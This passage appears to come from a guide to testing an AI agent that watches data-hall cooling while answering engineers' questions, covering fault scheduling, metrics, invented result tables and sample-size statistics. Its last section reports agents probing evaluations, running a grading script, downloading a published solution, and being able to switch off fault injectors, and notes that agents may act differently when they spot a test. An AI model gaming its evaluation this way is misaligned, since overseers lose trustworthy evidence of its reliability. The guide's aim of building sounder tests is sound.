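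The evaluator should start each fault at a random moment, because faults on a fixed schedule might always come just before a coolant check or just after an answer. The evaluator then repeats these faults at the same moments in the baseline. If the agent spends half its time answering questions, about half the faults will begin during an answer.

The test should include some events that need no action, such as a dip in flow that corrects itself within 10 seconds or a pump shutdown that maintenance staff have announced. These events reveal whether an agent acts at every opportunity, as do TriggerBench's negative scenarios and SentinelBench's tasks in which nothing happens.

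Harmless events can also distract an agent. In some runs, Clark and colleagues added two brief disturbances every five minutes, such as a network delay unrelated to the main fault. The share of correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 11 percentage points for all four combinations of agent and model. Agents tended to pursue the first plausible problem they found, and several times dismissed evidence of the real fault because it did not fit. The baseline should therefore include the same harmless events as the runs with conversation, or the evaluator might attribute their effect to the conversation.

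An agent that never looks can also handle a harmless event correctly. *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 34 tasks in which they had to watch a running application and name the problem, if there was one. Agents that checked only once were sometimes right by luck when the application was healthy. The best agent, Claude Code with a 2025 model, got 7 of the 34 right.

Tang and colleagues' classification of the errors shows what else the evaluator needs to record.

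| Share of errors | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 37% | Used one-off checks instead of watching continuously |
| 26% | Answered before monitoring or finishing its diagnosis |
| 26% | Collected the right data but misread it or did not analyse it |
| 11% | Checked only every 10 to 60 seconds and missed brief problems |

Agents also stopped watching the live system because they were absorbed in analysing earlier readings, even though nobody was talking to them. Without a baseline, an evaluator could easily conclude that a conversation had distracted them. The original test did not score speed. Yakushev and colleagues added a speed score when they reused these tasks for their log-reading experiment.

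Finally, some faults should occur together. One of Clark and colleagues' problems combines a fault that blocks users' requests with one that affects only a monitoring service, to test whether the agent recognises that the first is more urgent. In the data hall, a pump could fail at the same time as a temperature display.

### What to measure

The evaluator needs five measures, because an agent can improve on any one of them by doing worse on another.

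| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Miss rate | The share of faults that the agent does not deal with before the deadline, calculated separately for critical and minor duties |
| Response time | The time from the start of a fault to the right action, as a share of the deadline |
| Needless interruptions | The share of harmless events for which the agent breaks off an answer or starts a pump |
| Conversation quality | The share of questions that the agent answers correctly, and how long the engineer waits |
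| Correct resumption | The share of interrupted answers that the agent later completes, with nothing left out and no outdated readings |

In the invented coolant fault, the agent took 146 seconds to respond, or 122% of the 120-second deadline, so the response counts as a miss even though it was correct.

An average response time can be misleading if it leaves out misses. If an agent responds to three faults after 30, 40 and 50 seconds and never responds to a fourth, the average of its responses is 40 seconds. Counting the miss as the full time limit of 120 seconds raises the average to 60. Clark and colleagues similarly count every run that times out as the maximum of 1,800 seconds.

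Tests of resumption can cover the background duty as well as the conversation. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a failed database. Agents passed 91.5% of checks that the system worked again, 80.9% of checks that the repair would last and 38.9% of checks that they had cleaned up afterwards, although the cleanup checks came from only two tasks.

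For the cooling agent, the evaluator could check that coolant flow recovers, that it stays normal after the agent returns to the engineer, and that the agent requests a repair of the failed pump. An agent that rushes back to its answer might pass only the first check. Like Async-RBench's checklist, the test should also cover work that must continue, such as the next coolant check.

### Recognising graceful prioritisation

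Graceful prioritisation means dropping the least important work first as load rises, while critical duties still meet their deadlines. To recognise it, the evaluator needs to know how much work the agent could have done. The evaluator can make a rough estimate using scheduling theory if the harness can run checks between the steps of a response.

The cooling agent has time for everything with one engineer but not with two. Its two background duties take 26.7% of its time, and answering every question from two engineers would take 100%. The best possible agent would therefore perform both duties and use the remaining 73.3% of its time to answer about 73% of the questions.

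The next table shows invented results. All four agents face 300 coolant faults in each condition. Without any conversation, each misses 1% of the faults and does 1% of its alarm rounds late. The two columns about duties show results with two engineers.

| Pattern | Coolant faults missed | Alarm rounds late | Questions answered, one engineer | Questions answered, two engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
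| Graceful prioritisation | 1% | 3% | 98% | 70% |
| Uniform decline | 20% | 20% | 97% | 78% |
| Attention diversion | 50% | 85% | 99% | 96% |
| Dropping the conversation | 1% | 1% | 5% | 3% |

The first agent answers almost as many questions as it can without neglecting the coolant. The second gets worse at every task by about the same amount, which suggests that it is not ranking its work. Its miss rate is 19 points above its baseline. The third agent's miss rate rises by 49 points, but an evaluator who looked only at its conversations would think it was the best of the four.

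The first and last agents protect the coolant equally well. They differ most clearly with one engineer, when the last agent has time for everything but still ignores nearly every question. An operator might accept this in an emergency, but not during routine operation.

Two further runs would make the diagnosis more certain. First, the evaluator can raise the load in small steps to see the order in which the agent drops its duties. An agent that handles overload well should postpone the monthly filter inspection long before it delays an alarm round. Second, the evaluator can change which duty the instructions describe as critical. The coolant check is both the critical duty and the most frequent one, so an agent might protect it only because it is frequent. If the instructions put humidity first and the agent still neglects humidity to keep up the coolant check, it isn't following the priorities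 it was given.

These runs should use the same harness that the agent will have in service, since a harness can delay checks even when the model prioritizes its duties well. The evaluator should first turn off any watchdog timer or automatic pump start, since these would hide the agent's misses. A second set of runs with these safeguards on can then test how well the whole system works.

### How many faults are enough?

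A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of reliability. If an agent's true miss rate is p, its chance of getting through n independent faults without a miss is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence. The answer is approximately

p = 3/n

By the rule of three in statistics, an agent that handles 300 faults without a miss could still have a true miss rate as high as about 1%, though the rate may be much lower. At 1%, the agent would miss one event every ten days if it faced ten critical events a day, or one every ten years in a data centre with ten pump faults a year.

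If an agent faces ten faults a day, an evaluator would have to see it handle about 11,000 without a miss to rule out more than one miss a year. If each fault had its own ten-minute run, this would take 76 days, or about 18 hours with 100 copies running at once. The evaluator can't simply speed up the simulator's clock, because the model would then have less time to think than it would in service.

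#### Faults that share a session

It would be cheaper to put ten faults into each long session, but they would not be independent. An agent that has lost the coolant rule from its context may miss every later fault in that session. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of faults per session and ρ is the correlation between results in the same session. With ten faults per session and a correlation of 0.2, 300 faults provide about as much information as 107 independent ones. A perfect score would then allow a miss rate of up to 2.8%.

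Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by starting every attempt in a fresh environment. Long sessions are still worth running, because a deployed agent accumulates history, but the evaluator should analyse them by session.

#### Comparing conditions

Measuring diversion takes more faults than many evaluators might expect. An evaluator needs about 760 independent faults in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 3%. With 300 in each, the chance is only about 40%.

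Varying the three factors independently lets every run count towards all three comparisons. With 300 faults in each of the eight combinations, the evaluator can compare 1,200 faults during neutral conversations with 1,200 during upset ones, then regroup the same runs to compare easy conversations with hard ones.

The combinations also show whether one factor changes the effect of another. Here are some more invented miss rates.

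| | Neutral engineer | Upset engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 2% | 3% |
| Hard questions | 8% | 14% |

The upset engineer raises the miss rate by 1 percentage point when the questions are easy and by 6 points when they are hard. With 300 faults in each cell, the 95% confidence interval for the 6-point difference is roughly 1 to 11 points, while the 1-point difference could easily be chance. If the evaluator had compared only the first cell with the last, they would have seen a 12-point rise but could not have told how much came from the harder questions and how much from the engineer's distress.

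### Would the agent behave the same in service?

If an agent recognises the simulation as a test, it might be more careful than usual, which would make its miss rate look too low, or less careful because no real racks are at risk. Some agents also look for the grading system. Gao and colleagues flagged 27 risky actions among 16,511 recorded commands, and 22 of them were attempts to probe the evaluation. These came from 8 of the 18 combinations of agent and model. One ran the grading script, and another downloaded the published solution.

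Better isolation can keep an agent from detecting some tests. According to Clark and colleagues, an agent in AIOpsLab can see the programs that inject faults and could switch them off. *SREGym* hides its fault injectors behind a proxy. An evaluator can also use recorded conversations and sensor readings from a real plant, but no amount of realism can guarantee that the agent won't suspect a test.

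Drills on real equipment are a useful check on the simulated results. Staff could switch off one of two running pumps without telling the agent, with a technician ready to restart it. If the agent responds much more slowly than it did to the same fault in the simulation, those results are probably too optimistic. The drills would be too few to establish a miss rate, since even 20 without a miss would be consistent with a true rate of up to 14%.

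A second objection is that the test contains far too many faults. A cooling agent that sees a fault every ten minutes has good reason to expect another, but in service it might see nothing unusual for weeks. It might then become more reluctant to report a fault, as people do when they watch for rare signals. To test this, the evaluator can fill the agent's context with normal readings, such as the 2,880 from a full day of checks, before the only fault in a session. If the harness would normally summarise such a long history, it should also do so in the test.

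Frequent faults in a test also make an agent's alarms look more reliable than they would be in service. In the alarm-fatigue example, only 4.7% of the monitor's alarms were real. If half the checks had involved a fault, 98% would have been real. The evaluator should therefore report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then use the plant's own fault rate to estimate what share of alarms will be real.

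Neither change would make the simulation complete. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations don't fully capture uncertain sensors, an organisation's procedures or the need for human approval. Gao and colleagues warn that the error bars on their scores describe variation among their 12 tasks and do not set a limit on failures in service. The rule of three has the same weakness because it covers only faults like those in the test, so we can learn very little from 11,000 pump failures about how the agent would handle a burst pipe.

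The result also depends on what the agent was allowed to do. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in cloud operations, argues that an agent should get more authority only after tests at that level of authority show it can restore service with acceptable side effects. If a person approved every pump start during the test, the operator still doesn't know how the agent would behave if it could start the pumps itself.
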